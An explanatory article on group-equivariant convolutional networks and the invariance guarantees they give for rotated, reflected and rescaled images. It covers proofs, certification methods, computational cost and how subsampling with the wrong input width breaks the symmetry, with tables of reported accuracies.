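# Group-equivariant networks as guarantees against rotation, reflection and rescaling of images

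## What it means to guarantee invariance

Group-equivariant networks are neural networks, mostly for images, built so that when the input turns or flips, the output of each layer changes in a known, matching way. Researchers use them where an image's orientation has no meaning and should not affect a classifier's answer. Microscope images of tissue are the usual example. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and lays it on a glass slide, and no step determines which edge is the top. Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues (2020), in *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call the orientation of such a slide "strictly arbitrary".

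The standard image classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. This handles shifts, because moving a cell ten pixels to the right moves the filter responses by the same amount, but it doesn't handle rotations. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018), in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, trained convolutional networks to find tumour tissue in lymph node slides and saw "erratic fluctuations" in the predictions when they rotated or mirrored the input. Lafarge and colleagues plotted the prediction for single image patches against the angle of the patch, which in practice depends on how the slide was placed, in steps of 22.5 degrees. An ideal classifier would trace a circle because its prediction would be the same at every angle. Their ordinary network traced very uneven curves, even though its training had included quarter-turned copies,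 and it did worst on asymmetrical objects such as a dividing cell whose two sets of chromosomes are moving apart.

### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo without ever leaving the set. The four quarter turns (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) are the simplest useful case. Bekkers (2021), in *An Introduction to Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Continuous Groups*, gives the four formal conditions, and the quarter turns meet them all:

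- Closure: combining two members gives a member. A turn of 270 degrees followed by one of 180 makes 450, which is the same as 90.
- Identity: one member, the turn by 0 degrees, changes nothing.
- Inverse: every member has another that undoes it, as 270 undoes 90.
- Associativity: in a chain of three turns, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.

Rotations of at most 60 degrees in either direction fail the first condition, because two turns of 40 degrees add up to 80. Adding mirror images to the quarter turns gives a group with eight members.

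A group action connects the group to images by assigning each member $g$ a rule $T_g$ for changing them. The identity must leave every image unchanged, and applying $h$ and then $g$ must equal applying their composition once: $T_g(T_h x) = T_{gh}x$. Quarter turns of a square image satisfy this exactly, because they only rearrange the pixel values. A 45-degree turn moves values to points between the pixels, so software has to compute new values by interpolation (resampling), and the composition rule then holds only approximately.

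The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group's transformations produce from it. An orbit under quarter turns has at most four members. A pattern that looks the same upside down may have only two, and a plain grey square has one. The transformations can turn any member of an orbit into any other, so every member has the same orbit.

Now let $f$ be a layer or a whole network. It is equivariant if

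$$f(T_g x) = T'_g f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the group and every image } x.$$

Here $T'_g$ is the action of the same turn on the output, and it may look different from $T_g$. *Deep Learning for 2D and 3D Rotatable Data* (Della Libera, Golkov and colleagues, 2019) explains that we must know $T'_g$ from $g$ alone, without looking at $x$. (Some authors call equivariance "covariance".) A network that outlines tumours should be equivariant, so that the outline turns with the slide. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) gives the example of predicting a path from drone footage, where the prediction would be wrong if it stayed constant while the drone turned.

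Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ is the identity, so $f(T_g x) = f(x)$. A label such as "tumour" has no orientation, so a classifier should be invariant, giving the same label to every image in an orbit.

### From equivariant layers to an invariant answer

The common design keeps track of orientation through all the layers and drops it only at the end, because making every layer invariant would lose too much information. If the first layer discarded the direction of each edge, later layers could not determine how the edges fit together.

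The proof that this works is short. Suppose the first layer satisfies $f_1(T_g x) = T^1_g f_1(x)$ and the second satisfies $f_2(T^1_g z) = T^2_g f_2(z)$. Then

$$f_2(f_1(T_g x)) = f_2(T^1_g f_1(x)) = T^2_g f_2(f_1(x)),$$

so the two together are equivariant, and repeating the step covers a stack of any depth $L$. Add a final pooling step $p$ that ignores the last action, $p(T^L_g z) = p(z)$, and the turn drops out of the result altogether.

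A four-pixel image can show how a network's output becomes invariant to rotation. The image has 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and a filter adds the top row and subtracts the bottom one. Applying this filter in its four orientations, a quarter turn clockwise each time, gives −4, 2, 4, −2. Turning the image itself clockwise makes its rows 3, 1 and 4, 2. The same four filters then give −2, −4, 2, 4, which is the old list shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Most networks set negative numbers to zero between layers. This acts on each entry separately, so the shift remains, and 0, 2, 4, 0 becomes 0, 0, 2, 4. The maximum is 4 for both images. The mean, or any other operation that ignores the order of the list, would also stay the same. Group convolution is based on this use of a filter in every orientation, with the results kept in order. A real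 network does this at every position in the image and pools over positions as well as orientations.

The argument requires every layer to satisfy the equation, so it fails if even one layer does not. It does not depend on the values of the filters, so the result holds for an untrained network with random weights as well as for a trained one.

The guarantee also covers only the transformations in the group. When Lafarge and colleagues tested a network with four built-in orientations, its predictions still varied at angles between the quarter turns, in a pattern that repeated every 90 degrees. This is consistent with the invariance equation, which requires predictions to match only when the rotations differ by a multiple of 90 degrees.

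### Why training on rotated copies gives no guarantee

The easier and more common remedy is data augmentation, which means adding randomly rotated copies of the training images with the same labels. This usually helps, but training lowers the average error on the training images, whereas invariance must hold for every image, including those outside the training set. Augmentation doesn't force the weights to meet that condition. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, conclude that such training "can never yield provable invariance".

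Their measurements show how wide the gap can be. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and rotated each test image in steps of one degree. An ordinary network classified 93.98% of the upright images correctly, but only 1.31% of images were classified correctly at every angle. With augmentation, accuracy averaged over all angles was 75.99%, but the share classified correctly at every angle was only 44.71%. Adversarial training, which trains on the most damaging angles, raised that share to 50.21% but reduced accuracy on upright images to 69.32%.

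Large models trained on many slides show a similar pattern. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve networks that turn tissue patches into lists of numbers for other programs to use. For each patch they found the ten most similar patches, then rotated the images and checked how many of the ten remained. The average share ranged from 0.53 for the worst model to 0.85 for the best, where full invariance would give 1. Models trained on rotated patches scored significantly higher. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the test itself, since turning a square patch by 45 degrees changes what is in its corners, and agreement was lowest at such angles.

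At test time, some pathology systems classify all eight rotated and mirrored versions of a patch and average the results. Veeling and colleagues object that this multiplies the computation by eight and doesn't guarantee equivariance. The lack of a guarantee applies to the layers inside the network, but the averaged answer is guaranteed to be invariant. Gandikota and colleagues point out that this holds for any finite set of transformations that forms a group. Whichever version of the patch the system receives, it generates the same eight versions and so computes the same average. The method can't cover every rotation, because there are infinitely many angles between 0 and 360 degrees.

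### Constant, correct and robust to noise

Invariance guarantees that a network gives the same answer when an image is transformed, but not that the answer is correct. A program that answers "benign" to every image is perfectly invariant but useless. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) similarly describe a classifier with one fixed answer that would pass a standard robustness certification on every input despite low accuracy. If an invariant network misclassifies one image, it misclassifies every image in that image's orbit. The network that Veeling and colleagues built to respect quarter turns and mirror images classified 89.8% of test patches correctly, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary network of about the same size. To the extent that its symmetry is exact, it misclassifies each patch in the remaining 10.2% in all eight orientations, so turning the slide and classifying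 it again will not help.

The symmetry can also be wrong for the task. A rotation-invariant classifier has to give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) shows that if the true labels in every orbit split evenly between two classes, no invariant classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

Invariance does not guarantee robustness to noise. Adding a little noise to an image generally moves it to a different orbit, and $f(T_g x) = f(x)$ only ties together images on the same orbit, so the network can give the noisy image a different answer. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) argues that equivariant layers still make networks harder to fool, because they make the output change more smoothly with the input. Its evidence is mixed. A ten-layer network with equivariant layers throughout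 kept 64.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack that searches step by step for a small, harmful change to the pixels. On a version of the dataset with added blur, fog and similar damage, an attack of the same size left an ordinary network with 7.28% accuracy on average. One design with a rotation-equivariant branch did better, at 13.59%, but the three other partly equivariant designs did worse than the ordinary network, at about 3%. Any protection against noise therefore depends on the design and has to be measured.

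A certificate against noise also doesn't usually cover rotation, because it limits how far the pixel values may move in total, and turning a picture usually moves them much further. The two properties can be combined, however. If the answer stays constant for every image $x'$ within some small distance of $x$, and the network is exactly invariant, then the answer also stays constant for every turned version $T_g x'$ of each such image, because $f(T_g x') = f(x') = f(x)$. Schuchardt and colleagues show this in a more general form.

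### Three routes to a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer does not change over a stated set of transformed inputs. There are three main ways to get one.

The approach described so far guarantees invariance by construction, using layers chosen so that the equation holds for any weights. A variant rotates every input to a standard orientation before passing it to an ordinary network. In both cases, invariance is proved from the design, so there is no need to check individual images.

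Verification starts from a trained network and one image. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aim to check networks that detect runways during landing. For a classifier, they ask whether the correct class keeps the highest score at every angle in a given interval. The interval contains infinitely many angles, so the method computes limits on each pixel's value and passes them through the network (bound propagation). Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, that when a method fails to certify an image, either the answer really can change or the limits were too loose to show that it cannot.

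Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for pixel noise, that the margin of this vote determines how large a change is guaranteed not to alter the answer. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, extended the approach to rotation and scaling. The guarantee, called a certificate, applies to the voting procedure, and the network inside it may be as erratic as before. Because the vote is estimated from a sample, there is also a small chance that a certificate is false, which the *TSS* experiments set at 0.1%.

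Construction covers all images at once, while verification and smoothing produce certificates one image at a time. In its simplest form, construction suits a finite group of transformations such as the quarter turns, whereas the other two can handle an interval such as 30 degrees either way, which is not a group. Construction and bound propagation give certain results, while smoothing gives probable ones. Construction restricts the network's design and adds computation to its layers. Verification becomes harder as networks grow, and Li and colleagues note in their survey that a method which never wrongly refuses a certificate has to solve an NP-complete problem, a kind for which no fast general method is known. Smoothing works on large networks but needs many evaluations per image. In the *TSS* experiments, one certificate took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet, a large collection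 of photographs.

Guaranteeing invariance can lower accuracy, which is measured in two ways. Clean accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that a classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that are both classified correctly and certified. The program that always answers "benign" therefore has a certified accuracy equal to the share of images that really are benign, even though every answer it gives is certified. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier in the *TSS* experiments had a clean accuracy of 46.2% and a certified accuracy of 30.4%, while an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 74.4% but no certificates. With exact construction, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy because every image carries a certificate for the whole group.

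## Quarter turns and mirror images on a square pixel grid

Quarter turns and mirror images of a square image only rearrange its pixel values, so a network can be exactly symmetric under them. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, used this fact to build networks from group convolutions, which apply each filter in every orientation of a finite group and keep the results in order.

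### Why no pixel value changes

If we measure positions from the centre of the image, a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the value at $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. For example, the value just right of the centre, at $(1, 0)$, moves to $(0, 1)$, just above it. Whole-number coordinates stay whole, so every value lands on a pixel, and no two values land on the same one. If the image has an even number of pixels per side, the centre falls between pixels and the coordinates are halves such as 0.5 and 1.5, but the rule still works. Chidester, Do and Ma (2018), in *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the operation "merely a change of indices". A left-right mirror image moves $(a, b)$ to $(-a, b)$.

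*Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) points out that a filter has only four orientations that need no interpolation, or eight with flips, corresponding to the groups $C_4$ and $D_4$. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) derives upper limits on the error that a pixel grid causes. The terms in these limits that come from moving grid points vanish for whole-pixel shifts and 90-degree turns, but not for the other angles in finer rotation groups. In *REViT* (2026), an image transformer with built-in rotations and reflections, the measured equivariance error was near zero for most groups but larger for eight rotations, which include 45-degree turns.

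Convolution already handles shifts. The group p4 combines whole-pixel shifts with quarter turns. Each member $g$ moves pixel $p$ to $R^r p + t$, where $R$ is the quarter turn, $r$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and $t$ is the shift.

### The first layer and the later ones

An ordinary convolution computes one number for each shift of a filter $\psi$, by multiplying the image values by the filter values that lie over them and adding up the products. Cohen and Welling replaced the shift with any member $g$ of the group. If $x_k(p)$ is the value at pixel $p$ in colour channel $k$, the first layer (the lifting layer) computes

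$$z(g) = \sum_{p} \sum_{k} x_k(p)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}p).$$

Here $\psi_k(g^{-1}p)$ is the filter after $g$ has rotated and translated it. Each filter therefore produces four maps, one for each orientation, called the orientation channels.

The next layer receives a value for every position and every orientation, so its filters need weights for both:

$$z'(g) = \sum_{h} \sum_{k} z_k(h)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}h),$$

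where $h$ runs over the whole group and $k$ over the filters of the previous layer. Such a filter consists of four small grids of weights, one for each incoming orientation. Applying it a quarter turn further round means turning each grid and also moving the four grids along by one place. A filter that responds to a horizontal edge above a vertical one can then find the same arrangement when the whole picture lies on its side.

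To see what happens when the image turns, let $u$ be any member of the group. At pixel $p$ the transformed image has the value that the original had at $u^{-1}p$. Leaving out the sum over channels, the first layer gives

$$\sum_{p} x(u^{-1}p)\,\psi(g^{-1}p) = \sum_{q} x(q)\,\psi(g^{-1}uq) = \sum_{q} x(q)\,\psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}q\big) = z(u^{-1}g).$$

The first step replaces $p$ with $uq$, which leaves the sum unchanged only if $u$ maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself. The remaining steps rewrite the inverse. The proof for later layers is the same with $h$ in place of $p$, since multiplying every member of a group by $u$ only reorders the members.

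If $u$ is a single quarter turn, $u^{-1}g$ has orientation $r-1$ (modulo 4) and position $R^{-1}t$. So turning the image by 90 degrees turns each of the four maps by 90 degrees and moves the map for orientation $r-1$ to orientation $r$.

We can check this at a single position. Suppose the filter subtracts the pixel below the centre from the pixel above it ("top minus bottom"), and the image has 5 at the top, 2 on the right, 1 at the bottom and 3 on the left. Turning the filter anticlockwise step by step gives:

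- top minus bottom: 5 − 1 = 4
- left minus right: 3 − 2 = 1
- bottom minus top: 1 − 5 = −4
- right minus left: 2 − 3 = −1

Rotating the image a quarter turn anticlockwise puts 2 at the top, 1 on the right, 3 at the bottom and 5 on the left. The responses become (−1, 4, 1, −4). This is the old list (4, 1, −4, −1) with its last entry moved to the front, and the maximum is 4 both times.

A second layer preserves the pattern. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves (4, 1, 0, 0) for the original image and (0, 4, 1, 0) for the turned one. Each new entry is then the old entry in the same place minus twice the next one, counting round in a circle. The results are (2, 1, 0, −8) and (−8, 2, 1, 0), the same list moved round by one place. This works because the weights depend only on how far apart two orientations are. A layer that always gave the first channel the weight 1 and the second the weight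 −2 would break the symmetry.

### Pooling over orientations

Taking the maximum or the mean of the four channels at each position gives a single map that turns with the image. A classifier then also pools over positions, which makes its output invariant.

The choice of pooling affects how much information is kept. The mean of (4, 1, −4, −1) is 0, and with this filter it would be 0 for every image because opposite orientations cancel. Setting negative numbers to zero first gives a mean of 1.25. Pooling each filter separately also loses the angle between the patterns that different filters detect. For example, two filters that respond with (4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same maxima as two that respond with (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Chidester and colleagues instead applied a discrete Fourier transform to the responses of all the filters together and kept only the magnitudes. Shifting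 every list cyclically by the same number of places changes the phases but not the magnitudes, so the result is invariant and still distinguishes the two cases.

A network built to respect quarter turns can still change its answer when the image is turned, if its classifier treats the orientation channels differently. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built quarter turns into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and compared two ways of passing the four orientation channels to the classifier. The first used Fourier magnitudes and was invariant. The second passed on all four channels in order, with separate weights for each. Only about 69% of its predictions stayed the same under quarter turns, compared with 66% for the ordinary network, but it was more accurate than the invariant version by an average of 4.97 percentage points over nine datasets.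 Most of these datasets contain photographs, in which things usually appear upright, so orientation is useful information that an invariant classifier discards.

### What the proof requires

The proof makes several demands on the input and the network:

- The input must be square. A quarter turn makes an image of 200 by 100 pixels into one of 100 by 200, and cropping or stretching it back changes the values. A rectangle still allows half turns and mirror images.
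- Padding must be symmetric. Networks often add a border of zeros so that filters can reach the edge of the image. A border of equal width on all sides turns onto itself, but an extra column on the right would end up as an extra row at the top. Veeling and colleagues left out zero-padding altogether to prevent effects at the boundary.
- No layer may add a signal that depends on position, such as the row number of each pixel. Giving every position its own weight in the final layer causes the same problem.
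- Nonlinearities must act on each number separately and in the same way everywhere, as setting negatives to zero does.
- Normalisation must treat all orientations alike. Cohen and Welling use one bias and one scale for each set of four maps, and Veeling and colleagues compute the averages for normalisation over the whole set.

Layers that keep only every second pixel bring in a further condition, on the size of the image.

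Adding newer components can easily break parameter sharing across orientations by accident. Channel attention, for example, multiplies each map by a learned weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, found that the usual version would break the symmetry, so they computed one weight per filter and repeated it for every orientation. *GC-LIF* (2026) studies the problem in spiking networks, whose units build up a charge over time and fire when it passes a threshold. Slightly different thresholds across orientations caused errors in the output at the first time step, while different leak rates caused errors only at later steps, which a one-step test would have missed.

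The same work shows that testing only 180-degree rotations can miss a sign error in the code that reverses the direction of rotation, because a half turn gives the same result in both directions. Tests should therefore include a 90-degree turn.

The guarantee strictly applies only to exact arithmetic. Even in a correct program, the two outputs may differ slightly because computers round after each operation, and turning the image can change the order in which the program adds the same products. In *GC-LIF*, a stack of three blocks matched its theorem to within 32-bit rounding error. Differences this small can change a label only if the scores of the top two classes are almost equal.

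### Adding mirror images

A p4 network's guarantee does not cover mirror images. The filter "top minus right" shows this, though "top minus bottom" can't because it is its own mirror image. On the original image above, the four orientations of "top minus right" give (3, −2, −2, 1), with a maximum of 3. Mirroring the image swaps the pixel values 2 and 3, and the responses become (2, −3, −1, 2), with a maximum of 2.

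The group p4m adds reflections, so each filter has eight versions, four turned and four both mirrored and turned. The mirrored filter, "top minus left", gives (2, 2, −1, −3) on the original image and (3, 1, −2, −2) on its mirror image. Mirroring the image swaps the lists for the unmirrored and mirrored filters and reverses the direction of each. Both images therefore give the same eight numbers, with a maximum of 3. The formulas and the proof still apply because they hold for any group that maps the grid onto itself.

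Adding reflections to rotations slightly improved accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a collection of 327,680 lymph node patches made by Veeling and colleagues. Their p4m network reached 89.8% with 119,000 weights, compared with 89.0% for a p4 network with 125,000. An ordinary network with 128,000 weights, trained on rotated and mirrored copies, reached 88.1%. A p4m network with only 19,000 weights reached 89.3%.

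### The experiments of 2016

Cohen and Welling first tested their networks on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits turned by random angles. They trained on 10,000 digits, used 2,000 to choose the design and tested on 50,000. An ordinary network with seven convolutional layers misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. When they replaced its convolutions with p4 convolutions and halved the number of filters to keep the number of parameters about the same, the error fell to 2.28%. The best earlier method had an error of 3.98%. Because p4 covers only quarter turns, the network still had to learn the angles in between from the data.

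A third network, which pooled over orientations after every layer, had an error of 3.21%. This was lower than the ordinary network's error but clearly higher than the error from pooling once at the end, which supports keeping track of orientation until the last step. Chidester and colleagues later reduced the error to 2.00% by replacing the final pooling with the Fourier transform.

The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Cohen and Welling converted two existing designs, All-CNN and ResNet44, and trained them with and without flipped and slightly shifted copies of the images.

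| Network | Symmetry built in | Error, original images only | Error, with added copies | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | shifts | 9.44% | 8.86% | 1.37 million |
| All-CNN | p4 | 8.84% | 7.67% | 1.37 million |
| All-CNN | p4m | 7.59% | 7.04% | 1.22 million |
| ResNet44 | shifts | 9.45% | 5.61% | 2.64 million |
| ResNet44 | p4m | 6.46% | 4.94% | 2.62 million |

A wider p4m network with 26 layers and 7.2 million parameters reached an error of 4.19%. An ordinary network from other researchers had reached 4.17%, but with 36.5 million parameters.

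These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, and they measure accuracy on ordinary photographs rather than invariance. Surprisingly, the symmetry helped even though the objects in CIFAR-10 usually appear upright. This is probably because small patterns such as edges and corners occur in every orientation even when whole objects don't, so a network benefits from learning each pattern only once.

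Hölzl and colleagues found further evidence that the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the symmetry of the data. They trained networks from scratch on nine datasets, and the version that kept its orientation channels beat the ordinary one on all of them, by 10.26 points on average. The gain was largest, 27.87 points, on photographs of aircraft, which have a strong preferred orientation. It was only 1.85 points on the tissue images in PatchCamelyon, where orientation has no meaning. The number of training images predicted the gain, which fell by about 9.7 points for each tenfold increase. A small gain in accuracy on tissue images is therefore not evidence against the guarantee, which has to be judged separately.

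### What the extra orientations cost

Turning the filters takes almost no computation. A program can use a table of indices to get the turned copies of each small filter, then run a standard convolution with the enlarged set. The added computation comes from the size of that set.

An ordinary layer that takes in $K$ maps and produces $K$ maps has parameter and multiplication counts proportional to $K^2$. A p4 layer with $K/2$ filters has the same number of parameters, because each filter has four grids of weights for every incoming filter and $\tfrac{K}{2} \times 4 \times \tfrac{K}{2} = K^2$. But it takes in and produces $4 \times K/2 = 2K$ maps, so it needs four times as many multiplications. For p4m, the same calculation gives a factor of eight. *Accelerated Rotation-Invariant Convolution for UAV Image Segmentation* (2025), on images from drones, gives the same two factors.

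A designer can instead keep the total number of maps constant. A p4 layer with $K/4$ filters needs about as many multiplications as the ordinary layer but only a quarter of the parameters. Hölzl and colleagues took this approach. Their network had 8.44 million parameters, compared with 50.32 million for the ordinary ConvNeXt, and needed 10.85 billion operations per image instead of 17.37 billion. At first it still ran at less than half the speed, processing 1,089 images per second against 2,321, because the graphics processor had to carry out many small calculations and rearrange data between them. After the researchers reorganised the computation and tuned both networks, the speeds were almost equal, at 2,411 and 2,407 images per second.

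### Recent use on tissue and aerial images

On PatchCamelyon, the invariant network that Hölzl and colleagues trained from scratch classified 84.43% of tissue patches correctly, compared with 83.18% for the ordinary ConvNeXt. Adding quarter-turned copies to the ordinary network's training data lowered its accuracy slightly, to 82.47%. The version that kept its orientation channels reached 85.02%, but its lead over the invariant network is about as large as the variation between training runs, so full invariance reduced accuracy on these patches little or not at all.

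Pre-training on ImageNet made a bigger difference than symmetry. It raised the ordinary network to 90.37% and the version with orientation channels to 90.01%. Networks with built-in symmetry did better on average over all nine datasets without pre-training, but scored 2.84 points lower than ordinary networks with it. This helps explain why pathology now relies mostly on large pre-trained networks without built-in symmetry.

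In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) measured how stable nine large pathology models are when images are turned or mirrored. They classified each tissue patch once from a single view and once by averaging all eight turned and mirrored views. The two predictions agreed for 97.0% of patches on average, compared with 91.2% for general-purpose image networks. The pathology models' internal representations were hardly more invariant, but their predictions were more stable because the patches lay further from the boundary between two classes, so a turn rarely moved one across it. A turn can still change the prediction for a patch close to the boundary, whereas an invariant network's prediction stays the same however close the patch is.

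In aerial images, too, objects can point in any direction. Wu and colleagues built a detector with eight orientations and tested it on DOTA, a large set of aerial photographs. The detector has 18.1 million parameters and scored 79.12 on mean average precision, a standard 0-to-100 measure of detection quality. The ordinary detector they started from has 52.3 million parameters and scored 78.85. The symmetry is exact for quarter turns in the layers that extract features. The final part of the detector sends each orientation through its own branch, so the proof covers the predicted boxes only if those branches share their weights.

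Chen and colleagues also included a network with 12 million parameters and built-in $D_4$ symmetry, so averaging the eight views should change nothing. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.00 percentage points over four datasets, but by as much as 0.2 points in either direction on individual datasets, so a few predictions must have changed. The cause may be rounding, since they computed part of the results with 16-bit numbers, or subsampling, which can break the symmetry even in exact arithmetic.

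## How one pixel of input size breaks the guarantee

Most image networks use subsampling layers to shrink their feature maps, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. Some of these layers are convolutions that move the filter two or more pixels at a time, and others are pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with its maximum or mean. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, showed that such a layer can break the symmetry of a p4 network, and that changing the image width by one pixel can determine whether it does.

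### Sampling starts at a corner

Edixhoven (2023), in a master's thesis also called *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, illustrates the problem with an image five pixels wide. The pooling layer takes the maximum of a 2 × 2 block, then moves two pixels along. In the version below, the first digit of each value gives its row in the original image and the second gives its column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}11&12&13&14&15\\21&22&23&24&25\\31&32&33&34&35\\41&42&43&44&45\\51&52&53&54&55\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}22&24\\42&44\end{pmatrix}$$

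Turning the image a quarter turn clockwise and then pooling gives:

$$\begin{pmatrix}51&41&31&21&11\\52&42&32&22&12\\53&43&33&23&13\\54&44&34&24&14\\55&45&35&25&15\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}52&32\\54&34\end{pmatrix}$$

An equivariant layer would have produced the first result turned clockwise, with 42 and 22 in the top row and 44 and 24 below, but none of these numbers match the actual output.

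Pooling always starts in the top left corner. Only two blocks fit across five columns, so the layer ignores the last column and, likewise, the last row. Rotating the image 90° clockwise turns its bottom row into the left column, which the layer uses, and its top row into the right column, which the layer ignores. Relative to the picture, all the blocks have moved down by one row. This would not happen in an image four or six pixels wide, because the blocks would cover all of it.

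The proof for group convolutions required the rotation to map the pixel grid onto itself. A subsampling layer computes outputs at only some grid positions, so the rotation must also map that set of positions onto itself.

### The condition on width

Let $i$ be the width of a square input, $k$ the width of the filter or block, and $s$ the stride, the number of pixels it moves each time. If we number the pixels along one side from 0 to $i-1$, output number $x$ uses pixels $sx$ to $sx+k-1$.

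Mirroring the image sends pixel $a$ to $i-1-a$, so this window moves to the pixels from $i-k-sx$ to $i-1-sx$. The layer has a window there only if $i-k-sx$ is a multiple of $s$. Since $sx$ is always a multiple of $s$, the requirement is

$$(i-k) \bmod s = 0,$$

where mod gives the remainder after division. In other words, the windows must reach the far edge with no pixels left over. A quarter turn swaps rows and columns and reverses one direction, so it leads to the same condition. Edixhoven and colleagues derive it for quarter turns, and half turns and three-quarter turns follow by repetition.

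In the five-pixel example, $(5-2) \bmod 2 = 1$, so the layer fails. A layer with stride 1 always passes. With stride 2, the filter width and input width must be both even or both odd.

If the layer adds $p$ pixels of padding on every side, the effective width is $i+2p$ and the condition becomes

$$(i+2p-k) \bmod s = 0.$$

With stride 2, the term $2p$ does not change the remainder, so symmetric padding cannot fix a wrong width. Adding one extra column of zeros on the right would make the remainder zero, but the padding would no longer be symmetric.

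The proof holds for the network only if every subsampling layer meets the condition. If one layer fails, a plain grey image would still get the same answer after a turn, and other images may by chance, but the design no longer guarantees it.

### Why 224 pixels fail and 225 pass

ResNet is a widely used family of convolutional networks. Its usual input for ImageNet photographs is 224 pixels wide, and its standard layout halves that width five times. The table gives the width after each halving.

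| Step | Filter width | Stride | Padding | Starting from 224 | Starting from 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 2 | 3 | 112 | 113 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Start of stage 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 29 |
| Start of stage 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Start of stage 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

At width 224, the first convolution fails because $224+6-7=223$ is odd, and the other four steps fail too. At width 225, the same calculation gives 224, which is even, and every later step also passes.

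The fault is harder to see at width 224 than in the five-pixel example, because the leftover column is padding and the layer uses every pixel of the image. But the filter is centred on pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 222. After a half turn of the image, it is centred on what used to be pixels 223, 221, 219 and so on down to 1, so the two sets have no pixels in common. At width 225, the centres are the even pixels from 0 to 224, and a half turn maps this set onto itself.

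Only widths one larger than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 and 257, pass all five steps, as you can check by working backwards through the table. Other odd widths pass the first convolution but fail at a later step. For example, a width of 223 comes out of the first convolution as 112, which fails at the pooling layer.

### Training can make use of the gap

A failed condition matters more if training can widen the difference between a network's outputs for an image and its rotated copy, so Edixhoven and colleagues tested whether it can. They built a tiny p4 network with one group convolution (filter width 3, stride 2, padding 1), followed by the mean over all positions, the maximum over the four orientations and a final layer with two outputs. They trained it to distinguish a single image from its own quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do.

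With an image 32 pixels wide, the network learned to distinguish the image from its rotated copy perfectly. Its filter gave nearly opposite responses to the two, so pooling over orientations at the end did not remove the difference. With an image 33 pixels wide, the same design could not distinguish them at all. This agrees with the condition, since 32 − 3 is odd and 33 − 3 is even.

That network's task favoured breaking its symmetry, whereas a normal classification task does not inherently do so. The researchers therefore trained a p4 version of ResNet18, a small 18-layer network, to classify ImageNet photographs at the usual width of 224 pixels. During the 90 passes through the training data, they measured the equivariance error at five depths by comparing the feature maps of a rotated image with the rotated feature maps of the original. The error fell early on at every depth. After the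 30th pass, when they lowered the learning rate, it fell further in most of the network but rose steeply in the last stage, where it ended higher than it had been with random weights.

Edixhoven and colleagues repeated the experiment on the lymph node patches of PatchCamelyon with a 44-layer ResNet. The early layers have stride 1, and their equivariance error stayed at exactly zero. In the final stage the error again grew during training, although the orientation of these patches carries no information about the diagnosis. They saw that test accuracy did not seem to rise with the error.

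These curves show absolute error, so they can rise simply because the numbers in the maps get larger. Accuracy on rotated images is better evidence of how the broken symmetry affects the network's answers.

### Accuracy on upright and turned images

Edixhoven and colleagues trained ordinary ResNets and two kinds of p4 ResNet. They call a network "exact" if its input width meets the condition at every layer and "approximate" if it doesn't. They tested each network on the original images and then on all four quarter turns of them, averaging the four results.

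| Dataset | Original images: approximate | Original images: exact | Original images: ordinary | Four turns: approximate | Four turns: exact | Four turns: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.80% | 93.41% | 93.20% | 79.19% | 93.41% | 52.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.00% | 72.28% | 70.09% | 58.82% | 72.28% | 38.62% |
| ImageNet | 72.48% | 72.55% | 70.00% | 60.01% | 72.55% | 48.10% |
| Flowers102 | 86.28% | 86.65% | 82.18% | 83.32% | 86.65% | 68.78% |
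| PatchCamelyon | 87.52% | 87.40% | 85.35% | 86.66% | 87.40% | 82.43% |

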